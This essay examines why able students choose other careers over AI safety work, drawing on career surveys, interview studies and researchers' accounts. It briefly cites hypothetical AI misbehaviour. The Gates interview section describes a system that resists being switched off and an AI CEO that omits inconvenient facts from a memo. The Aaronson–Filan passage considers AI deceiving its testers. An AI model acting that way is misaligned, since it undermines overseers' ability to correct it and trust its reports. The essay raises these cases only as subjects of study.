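# Why talented young people choose other work over AI safety, and how far sceptical senior researchers deter them

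## Who are the young people in question, and what would count as being deterred?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Alignment is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The field is small and recruits heavily among students, but some students who could do the work and think the risk is serious do something else. Some prefer better-paid or better-known careers, some doubt that the field is any good, and others apply but can't get a place. Senior sceptics are established researchers who publicly doubt the risk, or doubt that AI safety research can reduce it. They may also deter some of these students, but nobody appears to have measured how many.

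### The work and the people who do it

Technical research gets most of the attention. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and has long recommended this field, describes the aim in its *AI safety technical research career review* as finding technical ways to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous behaviour. Some researchers study the inner workings of trained neural networks to see how they produce their outputs. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, or look for ways to supervise systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check. Policy people study and draft rules and advise governments. Security specialists protect AI companies and their models from theft and intrusion. Support staff run courses and fellowships, make grants, manage researchers, and handle contracts and payroll. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, a directory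 from September 2026, also lists hardware expertise and public advocacy.

People work on AI safety at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at non-profits such as METR, which measures what new models can do, in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

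80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 2026, puts the full-time workforce at a few dozen people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. The later figure comes from a count by Stephen McAleese, who listed the organisations he could find and used their websites to estimate how many staff at each worked on safety. His total was about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and about 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. That total is uncertain. A researcher at the Berkeley centre replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese listed, and that many academics do safety research outside organisations with safety in their name. The count also has errors in the other direction. It includes 25 people at one Cambridge institute, where a staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant.

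A looser definition gives a larger number. The web page *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes 80,000 Hours as estimating that "a few thousand people" work on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Using a narrower definition, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) reckoned in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at the big AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. About a thousand is a fair working figure for 2025, but it will soon be out of date. According to 80,000 Hours, two organisations in the field expect about 2,000 research fellows to go through training programmes in 2026. These programmes are funded placements of weeks or months that pair newcomers with an AI safety mentor.

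### Why one lost student might matter

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, that the state of alignment research was alarming. He compared the number of alignment researchers, about 300, with the number of machine learning researchers, perhaps 100,000. He estimated that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff worked on aligning systems more capable than their human supervisors, and wrote that those seven were not its most celebrated researchers. After reviewing the research under way, he judged that very little of it addressed the core difficulty. He proposed recruiting the world's best machine learning researchers, with money and urgency on the scale of the Moon landing or the American crash programme for covid vaccines.

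The essay's description of the field is out of date, since the technical headcount had roughly doubled by 2025, but a premise of its argument still matters. Aschenbrenner thought alignment was solvable and blamed the slow progress on the level and quality of the effort so far. If he was right, each very able recruit matters a lot. Some of his readers replied that alignment may be impossible even in principle, in which case recruiting brilliant people to work on it achieves little and the effort should go into slowing AI development.

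Around 2022, part of the field put even more weight on exceptional individuals, holding that only a handful of people of John von Neumann's calibre could supply the missing ideas and that the merely brilliant would get in the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest advocates, also thinks the right people are very rare, but he doubts that anyone can identify them by reputation. In a passage from his essay "AGI Ruin" quoted in *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, he argues that offering celebrated geniuses $5 million each would not produce great alignment work. He says they made their names in subjects where people can quickly tell good results from bad, and may do less well where nobody can. He also thinks they probably do not know where the real difficulties lie.

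The contrary view is that research mostly advances through many ordinary contributors. *You don't need to be a genius to be in AI safety* argues this from the history of science, citing figures such as Richard Abegg and Edmund Stoner, and adds that people can contribute without making a correct discovery. The analogy assumes that alignment resembles the sciences in which knowledge built up that way.

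Employers' accounts are more informative. yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 senior people in the field for MATS, a leading training programme, and sorted researchers into "connectors", who come up with new research directions, "iterators", who run experiments fast and learn from them, and "amplifiers", who manage and communicate. Nearly everyone wanted iterators, while few organisations wanted another connector. This seems to support the steady-work view, but according to the same interviews, most small safety organisations exist to pursue one connector's idea, so they would not exist without that person even though they do not need another.

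By late 2025, when MATS Research carried out 23 further interviews, the complaint had shifted towards a lack of experience, as organisations had plenty of talented juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Most of the technical organisations also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. Both sets of interviews record whom employers would like to hire, which is quite different from what would make AI safe.

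How much a deterred student matters therefore depends on which view is right. If a few people decide the outcome, a professor who deters one of them does great damage even if sceptics deter almost nobody else. On the steady-work view, the damage depends on the fraction of students deterred. Because senior researchers are scarce, some of the damage may also come later. When a student turns away at 21, the field loses little that year but may lose a supervisor ten years later.

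### How recruiters recognise promise

In practice, recruiters have judged "high potential" by markers that are visible early. They look for medals from the mathematical and informatics olympiads, top marks in mathematics and computer science, and fast, accurate programming. For policy work, they look for signs that someone will rise in government. These markers are informative, but less so than one would like.

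Eleven of the 34 mathematicians who won the Fields Medal between 1990 and 2022 had earlier won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). Gold goes to the top twelfth of contestants, a few dozen teenagers a year, so a third of the prizewinners is a very large share for such a small group. Still, a recruiter who looked only at gold medallists would have missed the other 23. The count also doesn't show how many gold medallists did nothing remarkable in research, because it covers only Fields Medal winners.

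Li (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, checked how many of a panel of language models recognised each medallist from China's 2009 national informatics olympiad. Most scored near zero. The highest score, 0.39, belonged to a gold medallist who is now a professor at Stanford. The best-known silver medallist tied with the best-known bronze medallist at 0.22. The bronze medallist is Li himself, who placed near the bottom of the contest. What the medallists later built explained their recognition better than the colour of their medals did. Recognition by language models measures fame, so a brilliant researcher at a secretive company would score zero.

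Tests of ability show much the same pattern. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) reviews a 1952 study in which the psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent scientists and found median scores that fewer than one person in 10,000 reaches. The review concludes that high ability is necessary for scientific success but certainly not sufficient. Roe tested people who had already succeeded, so her results provide evidence about whether high ability is necessary but very little about whether it is sufficient. Early research is a more direct sign of scientific talent. *Identification of young talented individuals in the natural and life sciences* (2022) found that scientists with strong early publication records had more citation impact over the rest of their careers than a control group. Early papers in top-quartile journals were the best of the predictors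 it tested. These findings are averages over tens of thousands of authors and don't reliably predict how any one of them will do.

The difficulty is greater in AI safety, because transcripts do not show what employers most want. Few of the people whom yams and colleagues interviewed thought that intelligence or coding tests could identify a future connector; most of them trusted weeks of conversation with several experts. MATS Research heard in 2025 that the scarcest skill was research taste, the ability to choose a promising problem and narrow it to a workable size. It also heard that employers learned more about someone from having worked with them than from their credentials or publications. An olympiad medal means even less for policy jobs. Interviewees said that many technically strong candidates did not know how government works, and that people learn this mostly by working there.

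Nobody can list the students whose loss would matter most, so "high-potential" is best read here as "having a better than usual chance of doing valuable work, as far as anyone can tell when they are twenty".

### From hearing of the field to staying in it

A student takes six steps to end up in AI safety: hearing of it, coming to believe the risk is serious, coming to believe they could help, applying, being accepted, and staying. Students drop out at every step. The six students described below are invented.

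Marta is the best mathematician in her year at a provincial university where nobody mentions AI safety, and she becomes an actuary without having heard of it. Kofi hears of it, spends a summer reading the arguments, finds what he thinks is a fatal flaw, and goes into robotics. Leila thinks the risk is real and wants to work on it, but her thesis supervisor, whom she admires, tells her that no useful research is possible yet. She believes him and chooses computer vision. Daniel is halfway through an application when a trading firm makes him an offer, and he finds that he would rather trade. Wen applies to four training programmes and gets into none. Ruth spends a good year at a safety non-profit, then learns that the only professor who could supervise her doctorate will not take a student on that topic. She moves to capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able whatever its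 effect on safety.

Losses at successive steps compound. If 70 per cent of the hypothetical students got through each step (an invented figure), about 12 per cent would get through all six. A sceptic's influence at one step could be real and still explain only a small part of the total loss.

### Which of them were deterred?

A diverted person is able to do AI safety work and inclined towards it, but does something else for any reason. A deterred person is a diverted person who does something else because of what someone else said or did, and who would otherwise probably have applied or entered the field. The inclination must have existed before the discouragement but need not have survived it, since otherwise the definition would exclude anyone whom a sceptic had talked out of the idea.

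Marta was not deterred, because she had no inclination towards AI safety to lose. A lecture or a student group would have helped her. Kofi did change his mind, but he was not deterred either, because he assessed an argument and it persuaded him. This would be true even if he had found the argument in an essay by a famous sceptic. If the argument is good, the field had no right to keep him, and if it is bad, the field needs a better reply. Daniel preferred other work. Wen applied and was turned away, because there was no place or supervisor for her or because other applicants were stronger, and this could have happened without any sceptic's influence.

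That leaves Leila and Ruth. Leila deferred, which means she adopted a view because of who held it, without assessing the argument for it. Ruth ran into gatekeeping, the control that senior people have over supervision, jobs, funding and publication. She may still have fully believed the case for AI safety. Only these two kinds of case count as deterrence here, and they can arise at other steps too. A professor's contempt might persuade one student that the risk is imaginary and keep another, who still believes in it, from sending off the form.

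Leila counts as deterred whether her supervisor was right or wrong. Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible, and many students enter AI safety because they defer to eminent people who worry about it.

In practice, most people who accept an argument from a distinguished professor do so partly on its merits and partly because of who made it. A rough test is whether the same argument would have persuaded them if it had come from a stranger. A student who takes a trading job and afterwards explains that the experts think AI risk is overblown counts as deterred only if he would have turned the job down without the experts' influence. His own account of what he would have done may be unreliable.

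80,000 Hours suggests, without giving data, that the most capable people may be the easiest for clumsy recruiters to discourage, since they often have high standards and good alternatives. The same guide calls it "pretty rare" for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but acknowledges that people who never join are hard to survey. A questionnaire for AI safety researchers would miss someone like the hypothetical Leila, who works on computer vision.

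## What do talented students do instead, and what draws them there?

About half of Harvard's graduates now go into finance, consulting or large technology companies. Fortune (2025) reports that one in twenty entered finance, consulting and similar work in the 1970s and one in four did so twenty years later. For the class of 2025, the annual survey by the Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, put finance at 21 per cent, technology at 18 and consulting at 14.

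Shu (2016), in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?*, traced the first step after graduation for just over half of MIT's science and engineering majors from the classes of 2006 to 2008. Of those traced, 46 per cent began graduate study in science or engineering, 19 per cent took jobs in those industries, and about 9 per cent went into finance.

Career surveys don't record whether respondents had leaned towards AI safety, so they show how strong the competition is but not how many people the field has lost to it.

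### How students learn to want the same few jobs

Binder, Davis and Bloom (2016), in *Career Funneling*, studied how so many students at elite universities come to want jobs in management consulting by the age of 21, when few teenagers do. In 2013 and 2014 they interviewed 29 people from Stanford and 27 from Harvard, of whom 39 were still students and 17 had graduated within the previous three years. Each interview lasted one to two hours and covered how the person had first heard of various professions, which ones had high or low status, and what they hoped to do later.

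Almost all of them had arrived knowing nothing about the jobs they would later compete for. Two of the 56, both children of Wall Street parents, had some basic knowledge of finance, and nobody knew anything about consulting. One Harvard student had thought a career in finance meant being a bank teller or an accountant. He later became an officer of one of the university's main investment clubs.

Consultancies and banks recruit students early. A Stanford graduate recalled that the consulting firm Bain held an information session on the first day of classes. Applications to the three leading consultancies closed about two weeks later, and applicants knew within another week whether they had an interview. Banks and consultancies spend hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year on such recruiting, according to earlier research that Binder and colleagues cite. A Harvard senior said the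 careers office had one section for consulting, one for finance, a clump for non-profits, and "other". Another Harvard student had been heading for public service, but he joined what he called a stampede of applications because he was afraid of missing something. He had a banking internship by his second year.

Competition makes these jobs more attractive. Students who have been winning contests since childhood see their cleverest friends competing for the jobs, and they treat an offer as proof of how they rank. The firms also reassure frightened English and economics majors that they can join without relevant skills and will be taught. Small AI safety organisations can promise this to very few people because they are short of senior staff to supervise juniors.

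Students also learn which jobs to look down on. A Stanford graduate who cared deeply about education gave up her plan to train as a teacher because, she said, "You can't just be a teacher after graduating from Stanford." She planned instead to take a master's degree and work for a foundation or run a group of schools. In her account, her classmates' idea of a worthy job was enough to change her mind, without any professor arguing against teaching.

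Many of those who took the prestigious jobs did not plan to stay. In the Crimson's 2014 survey, 31 per cent of Harvard seniors were going into finance or consulting, but only 6 per cent wanted to be there in ten years. The most common ten-year hopes were health care, research and entrepreneurship. Binder and colleagues heard the same in their interviews, where people often described the first job as a way to gain time. A student interested in AI safety can likewise plan to spend two years at a bank, then return to the field with savings and a prestigious employer on the CV.

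Some do leave finance, but Shu found that most stay. According to LinkedIn profiles from August 2014, at least six years after graduation, 61 per cent of the MIT science and engineering majors who had started in finance still worked in it. Nearly 90 per cent of those who had started in science or engineering were still there, and fewer than 5 per cent had moved to finance. The MIT graduates may have been keener on finance from the start than the Harvard seniors, so the figures do not show that 61 per cent had planned to leave but stayed. Still, a student who plans to come back to AI safety later probably can't count on doing so.

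The interviews are much better evidence of how the funnel works than of how strongly it affects students. Binder and colleagues found their first interviewees through student clubs for finance, consulting and law, and 55 per cent of the final sample were considering finance or consulting. The study also had no comparison campus where these firms do not recruit. It does show that the favoured employers change. The State Department and the CIA took many elite graduates in the 1950s and 1960s, and medicine, law and corporate business did in the 1970s and 1980s. During the fieldwork, so many students said technology had overtaken law in prestige that the researchers rewrote their interview plan. Working at a frontier lab could therefore become a standard ambition within a few years. Working in AI safety could too, but only if the field had enough places to make applying seem worthwhile.

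### Does finance take the ablest?

Trading firms want the same mathematical talent that AI safety recruiters look for. Of the MIT mathematics majors in Shu's data, 24.5 per cent went straight into finance, a larger share than in any other science or engineering subject. That figure doesn't show whether finance gets the best of them.

Shu tested this by matching MIT's records of its graduates to American patents. She compared science and engineering majors who graduated between 1994 and 2008 with others of the same year, subject and background. Those with a grade average one standard deviation higher (roughly the step from the middle of the class to the top sixth) were 28 per cent more likely to later hold a patent, and had 40 per cent more patents. In the classes of 2006 to 2008, they were also 44 per cent less likely to enter finance, a drop of 3.9 percentage points from a base of 8.8 per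 cent. This held for trading and quantitative analysis as well as for investment banking. The mathematicians and engineers who chose finance were about 50 per cent more likely to have joined a fraternity or sorority, or to have played varsity sport.

She found a similar pattern among 462 people from 82 universities who had done well in the Putnam, the leading American mathematics competition for undergraduates. The winners were less likely than the others to work in finance and more likely to work in research.

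Graduates who took jobs in engineering or software had grades much like those of graduates who went into finance. The strongest students mostly went to graduate school instead, so these results do not mean that top students especially dislike finance.

Shu also used the 2008 financial crisis as a test, because jobs in finance suddenly became scarce. Students already in their second or third year did not change majors. Among those who had just arrived, 3 to 4 per cent switched towards science and engineering, and those who switched had below-average academic records on entry. Shu concludes that if finance diverts future innovators at all, it does so when they choose what to study rather than when they graduate.

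Her findings on grades and first jobs come from the classes of 2006 to 2008, who graduated long before frontier labs were hiring. Patents also reward depth in an established subject, whereas AI safety employers say they most lack people who can choose a good problem in an unsettled one. With those reservations, the results suggest that AI safety competes for the most promising researchers mainly with the rest of science, rather than with finance. That matters for how much influence senior sceptics have, because a sceptical professor has little influence over a student who wants to be a trader but may well be supervising one who wants a doctorate.

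### What a graduate gives up

The Crimson's survey of the class of 2024 gives a rough idea of the difference in pay. More than two-thirds of those entering finance, consulting or technology reported a starting salary of at least $110,000, before signing and performance bonuses. The great majority of those going into research or academia reported less than $70,000. The gap between those thresholds is $40,000 a year, or $120,000 over three years before tax. For most pairs of graduates the gap is larger, because $110,000 is the bottom of one range and $70,000 the top of the other. It is probably much larger for someone choosing between a trading firm and a doctoral stipend.

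People who go into AI safety can also lose income between placements, because training programmes pay for only weeks or months. Suppose, for illustration, that a graduate goes unpaid for six months of the three years. At a rate of $70,000 a year she earns $175,000, against $330,000 in the better-paid job, and the gap grows to $155,000. These sums leave out pay rises, which can be steep in finance.

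Shu cites a study which found that financiers with postgraduate degrees earned less than 5 per cent more than comparable engineers in 1980 and over 30 per cent more by the early 2000s. But many able people accept lower pay for work they like. Shu also cites evidence that biologists choosing a job after a postdoc gave up income for the freedom to do independent research.

In the interviews by Binder and colleagues, students mostly talked about money as security or as proof of success. A Harvard student who was the first in her family to go to college was attracted by a secure income, though she did not expect to apply. None of the eight students from working-class families was considering finance, and just over half of the careers they were considering were in teaching, public service, non-profits or creative work. Eight students are far too few to generalise from, but their plans fit poorly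 with the idea that those who need money most are the most likely to pursue it.

### The frontier lab

Unlike a student who joins a bank, one who joins a frontier lab hasn't necessarily left AI safety. The labs employ many of the field's researchers, so the student may be doing what people in the field hoped for.

The best reason for joining an AI lab is access to the newest models, the computing power to experiment on them, and many skilled colleagues. Even people who advise every student to stay away credit Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark alignment experiments and a large part of the world's research into how neural networks work internally. Supporters of joining add that a safety-minded employee gains practical experience, can influence the company's decisions, and may later be in a position to warn the public. They also argue that somebody will take the job anyway, so it should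 be somebody who worries about the risk.

Opponents reply that safety work at a lab speeds up the development of the AI it is meant to make safe. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards answers they prefer. This helps control what a model does, but it also turned language models into chatbots that companies could sell. Developers can likewise use tests for dangerous abilities as targets to improve on. A lab may also keep a valuable safety result secret, and the researcher who found it may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere. These points reflect a wider doubt about whether current safety research works at all.

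They also doubt that joining a lab brings much influence. A new employee has little say over how fast the company moves, and many of the safety-minded people who tried to steer OpenAI have left. The most sensitive information goes to senior staff. A whistleblower can usually act only once, and may wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders. As for experience, labs are so selective that anyone they hire as a researcher could probably do good work elsewhere.

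For a recent graduate, the objections to the influence and whistleblowing arguments seem right. The replacement argument is also weaker than it looks. If an equally skilled engineer would otherwise take a capabilities job, a graduate who takes it does little extra harm, but by the same reasoning she may do little extra good in a safety job. The access argument is stronger, at least for someone whose research needs the newest models and whose employer will let her publish it. Whether the benefit of access outweighs the help she gives the company depends on whether its safety research changes what it builds or mainly makes it easier to defend building more.

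Even a student who joins an AI company to do alignment may not stay on safety. Other work there needs much the same skills, the company's income depends on more capable models, and most of the posts are outside safety, as Aschenbrenner's 2023 estimate for OpenAI suggested. If she is improving a product two years later, she has left the field, but a training programme that recorded only its alumni's employers would still count her as a success.

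### Mathematicians in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics has lately given mathematicians a reason to consider the labs that is largely separate from recruiting or pay. AI systems have begun to prove theorems that would once have made a mathematician's career, sometimes at the request of amateurs. In 2026 an academic mathematician wrote on an online forum for people concerned about AI risk that colleagues were losing faith in the value of their life's work. The mathematician said that senior researchers were leaving for frontier labs, and that some of the very best were going to OpenAI without having spent five minutes considering the risk of human extinction.

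The writer mainly wanted them not to go, and saw recruiting them to alignment as a bonus. Private conversations had persuaded about twenty acquaintances that the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 5 per cent. A year earlier, colleagues had just stared in disbelief at the argument. Now they still stared, but then asked what they should do instead, and the writer had no good answer.

Other participants disagreed about what to tell them. One complained that many of the mathematical problems in alignment are badly defined or too hard to make progress on. Another doubted that anyone can point even a very able newcomer to the parts that matter. But one mathematician had just opened a public collection of problems grouped into eight research agendas, and a mathematical physicist was already leaving a postdoctoral post for AI safety. According to the original writer, a new Fields medallist had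 joined OpenAI to work on safety, so the company was hiring mathematicians for safety as well as other work.

This is one person's view of one discipline, addressed to readers who already shared the worry, and it doesn't include how many people are leaving. If it is accurate, most of the departing mathematicians were neither diverted nor deterred, because the field had lost them before any sceptic spoke.

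### Looking for work that AI will not take

AI is also affecting what some students choose to study. In October 2025 Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education non-profit, surveyed 3,801 American college students online. Among bachelor's students, 42 per cent had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI, and 13 per cent said they had already changed it, according to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* (2026). The respondents had chosen to join a survey panel, so they may differ from students in general.

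Technology students, whose subject AI safety depends on, are among the most worried. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports from the same survey that 70 per cent of them were having second thoughts, against 52 per cent of engineers. The figure was only about 36 per cent in the natural sciences, going by the shares GZERO Media reports. It was 71 per cent among vocational students, even though trades have a reputation for being safe from automation.

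EAB, an education company, surveyed 9,516 recent school-leavers in February and March 2026. In its report, *Uncertainty Around AI’s Impact on Careers Clouds Students’ College Decisions* (2026), 42 per cent expected AI to influence their choice of career, and about 10 per cent of first-year students had already changed their planned major. Pam Royall, who co-wrote the report, said in an interview carried by WTOP that some students were moving towards data science and engineering while others were moving away from technology, business and creative work. Half of respondents chose "uncertain" from a list of ten words to describe their feelings about AI and their careers, and 13 per cent chose "optimistic".

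The most recent of these surveys, which the broadcaster CNBC ran with SurveyMonkey (2026) in August, found that 39 per cent of respondents in education had considered changing their field of study or coursework, and 31 per cent had changed or considered changing the industry they were aiming for. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) reports the second figure as the share who had changed their career plans, which is a much stronger claim. SurveyMonkey separates those who had changed from those who had only considered it for workers as a whole, but not for students, and puts them at 10 and 13 per cent of workers. Across both groups, the most common destination was technology, media and telecommunications, at 23 per cent, just ahead of health care, education and social assistance. Construction, skilled trades and utilities drew 12 per cent, and finance,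 property and business services 8 per cent.

Others think of working for themselves. In a Harris Poll survey of 1,007 Americans aged 18 to 25, conducted in August 2026 for Just Capital's *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?* (2026), 24 per cent of the recent graduates were starting a business, or considering it, because of concerns about AI. But a Stanford engineer told Binder and colleagues that classmates arrived hoping to found the next Facebook, then learned how precarious start-ups are and chose established companies.

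All these questions concern courses and jobs, so the answers don't measure whether students have heard of AI safety or fear human extinction. The surveys do show how many students' plans could still change, including those of people with useful skills. The Los Angeles Times article *College students are in search of 'AI-proof' majors* describes a computer science graduate from the University of Chicago who applied for about 50 jobs without getting an interview. He began a master's degree and found part-time work advising companies on AI. A data science student at the University of Virginia, whose advisers could not tell her whether her subject had a future, was thinking of switching to studio art.

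## Why do people who take the risk seriously still work on something else?

Many people who accept an argument for worrying about AI do not want to work on the problem. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports on interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. One question was about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of those who called the argument valid, 37 also answered a question about whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, nine were interested with reservations, and 25 said no.

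Some of the 25 may not have been very worried, since people can call an argument valid in conversation without taking the risk seriously. But they had at least got past the first objection. Apart from pay and prestige, most of the reasons that people like them give are about the work itself or the people who do it.

### Gates's interviews

Gates picked 92 of the 97 at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. Other people recommended the remaining five. Most interviewees were early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, 38 were doctoral students, and only three were full professors.

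Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to replace people in all current jobs, then presented two arguments for concern. The first was the alignment argument above, illustrated with an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. The second was that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off or limiting it. The AI chief executive might leave inconvenient facts out of a memo because its plans needed human approval. Gates then asked many of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment.

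Three-quarters said at some point that such advanced AI would arrive eventually, though only about a third of those thought it might come within 50 years. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58 per cent) called it valid. Of the 91 who responded to the argument about switching off, 55 (60 per cent) called it valid. Among academics who responded to both arguments, 44 per cent accepted both. These shares are generous because they include anyone who ever called an argument valid, including at least 18 people who called the alignment argument invalid at another point.

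People who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to want to work on it as people who did not. Twelve of the 37 who accepted it (32 per cent) were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with four of the 13 who did not accept it (31 per cent). Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments whether they wanted to work on alignment, so those 13 may have been unusually sympathetic. Even so, the figures suggest that persuading people of the argument is a small part of recruiting them.

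Those who said no mostly felt the problem was not theirs to address, because they had other priorities, interests or skills. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first, and others thought they were too far from the forefront to be useful. Almost all of the 13 who expressed interest said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Gates suspects that many people thought they were being asked whether they had room for an alignment project close to their existing research. If so, recruiters should offer concrete projects instead of general philosophy.

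A follow-up, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, compared machine learning researchers' reactions to several readings. They most liked a series by Jacob Steinhardt, who is also a machine learning researcher, and tended to dislike Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard.

The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, so the percentages are out of date. At that time, 76 per cent of the participants had heard of AI safety and only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Gates also found that people who accepted both arguments tended to come from higher-ranked universities and to have a higher h-index, a measure that combines how much someone publishes with how often others cite their work. This counts against the idea that the best researchers scorned the subject, but the sample included so few senior people that it is weak evidence about professors.

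### Nothing definite to work on

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who made his name in quantum computing, had known the arguments about AI risk since about 2005 but stayed out of the field. When readers of his blog asked what would persuade him to work on alignment, he said he would need a technical question, even a small one, that somebody might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record when he worked on subjects only because he felt he should. Money mattered less, though about $500,000 might help him justify a year's leave to his family if a team had interesting problems for him.

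On a podcast about AI safety research, he told the host, Daniel Filan (2023), that an important problem is not enough to make a science. Researchers also need either a clear mathematical theory or experimental data, because they need something external to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory for decades before it had interesting experiments, while deep learning had plenty of data and hardly any theory. Alignment had neither, and reasoning about what an arbitrarily powerful mind would do struck him as close to theology. In his account, the complaint that alignment has no well-posed problems is much the same as the complaint that it gives no quick feedback.

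Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange on the blog and wrote to ask whether Aaronson was serious. In his June 2022 post *OpenAI!*, Aaronson announced that he was taking a year's leave to join the company. He gave two reasons for his new optimism. Paul Christiano, a former student of his who had entered the field years earlier, had helped lay the foundations of a mathematical theory. More importantly, researchers could now test their intuitions on systems such as the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2.

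Aaronson arrived at OpenAI without a project. One idea was a theory of how to learn when a single wrong query might kill the learner, and another was to study how a weak system could check the work of a stronger one. He also worked on watermarking, which gives a model's output a hidden signal that shows where it came from. He stayed two years instead of one. By May 2024, he was still trying to get watermarking deployed, Leike had resigned, and OpenAI was splitting up the team he had joined. Even so, Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject now seemed "like a huge mistake", and that he planned to recruit students to it. *Theory and AI Alignment* reports that he has since begun building a group at Austin with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety formerly called Open Philanthropy.

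The objection that kept him away seems to have been sincere, and he dropped it when he had systems to experiment on and an invitation from people with problems to solve. But he was a well-known professor who could take leave and return to his post. OpenAI is unlikely to invite a student who writes on a blog that she would like a good problem to work on.

Theorists now have more safety work to choose from. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025), the institute's chief scientist, described its £15 million fund and a conference meant to bring in experts on complexity theory, machine learning theory and software verification, including people new to safety. The topics in Aaronson's talk abstract, *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, include watermarking, the inner workings of neural networks, and guarantees about how a model will behave on inputs unlike its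 training data.

The field therefore seems to have definite problems to work on, but it is less clear whether solving them would solve alignment. In 2024 Aaronson told a reader that problems of the form "formalize X" were "a dime a dozen", but that good conjectures ready to prove or disprove were much rarer. According to *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving said at the October 2025 conference that nobody yet knew whether alignment was a security problem, with the AI as adversary, or a search for training conditions that lead to good behaviour.

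Better experiments may not solve the feedback problem either. Filan objected that the frightening failures might appear only in systems clever enough to deceive the people studying them, in which case tests on weaker systems could teach the wrong lessons. Aaronson replied that deception would develop gradually, like other abilities, so researchers would see clumsy attempts before skilled ones. He conceded that the problem sounded impossible if the ability to deceive arrived all at once. A student who expects a sudden jump therefore has reason to doubt that today's experiments will help, though that may be a better reason to work on policy than to do something unrelated.

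### Not clever enough, or not enough time

Some people rule themselves out. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a collection from the GPT-3 era, includes an interview with Toon, who had worked on the defunct organisation RAISE. He thought he was in a perfect position to try alignment research but wouldn't, because he didn't want to spend six months getting nowhere. He blamed a myth that only the super smart could contribute, and said that funders "seem to think you need to be the next Einstein".

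The best reply to the myth is that employers say they need people who can run experiments and learn from them. Toon's worry was more practical. He suggested giving beginners regular calls with someone who would tell them what to do, and enough money to pay their bills in the meantime. Training programmes now offer both to the people they admit.

Other people think it is too late to start. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told the news site Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing (*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*). By the same reasoning, a student would be foolish to begin a six-year doctorate. But that is a reason to take a quicker route into the field, such as a few months' training followed by engineering work, rather than to leave it.

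Some of the people Gates interviewed held the opposite belief, that the work can wait. Those who expected AGI later were less interested in alignment, and none of those who thought AGI would never arrive expressed interest. All three who already worked on alignment expected AGI within 50 years. Aaronson used to raise a similar objection, asking what anyone wanted him to do about the danger today, even if it was enormous.

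One reply is that the field is already short of supervisors, whose skills take time to develop, as an anonymous participant in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* pointed out. If advanced AI is 20 years away, someone who starts now could develop those skills well before it arrives.

A more ambitious reply uses expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. One prospective researcher put the chance of AGI at 10 per cent within ten years and 50 per cent within 50 years, and calculated that a safety career would still do tremendous good, much of it for people in the far future. Commenters objected that the calculation used the average researcher's impact for a newcomer, when one extra person usually adds less. They also argued that other work to benefit the future might be worth just as much. The argument about training supervisors needs fewer assumptions and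 is more convincing.

### Fear of helping capabilities, and fear of the subject

Some of the people most worried about AI hold back from safety research because they fear it will speed up the danger. Janus, from the research group Eleuther, said in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* that the group had many ideas for experiments that it neither ran nor discussed, because they might increase capabilities. Janus also feared that raising awareness of alignment would attract many more capabilities researchers than safety researchers, but added that so many people were already working on capabilities that a few more might make little difference.

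That last point has become stronger as the industry has grown. The fear is still a good reason to choose some safety topics over others and to think before publishing. It can also justify leaving AI altogether, but it isn't a sensible reason to take a capabilities job.

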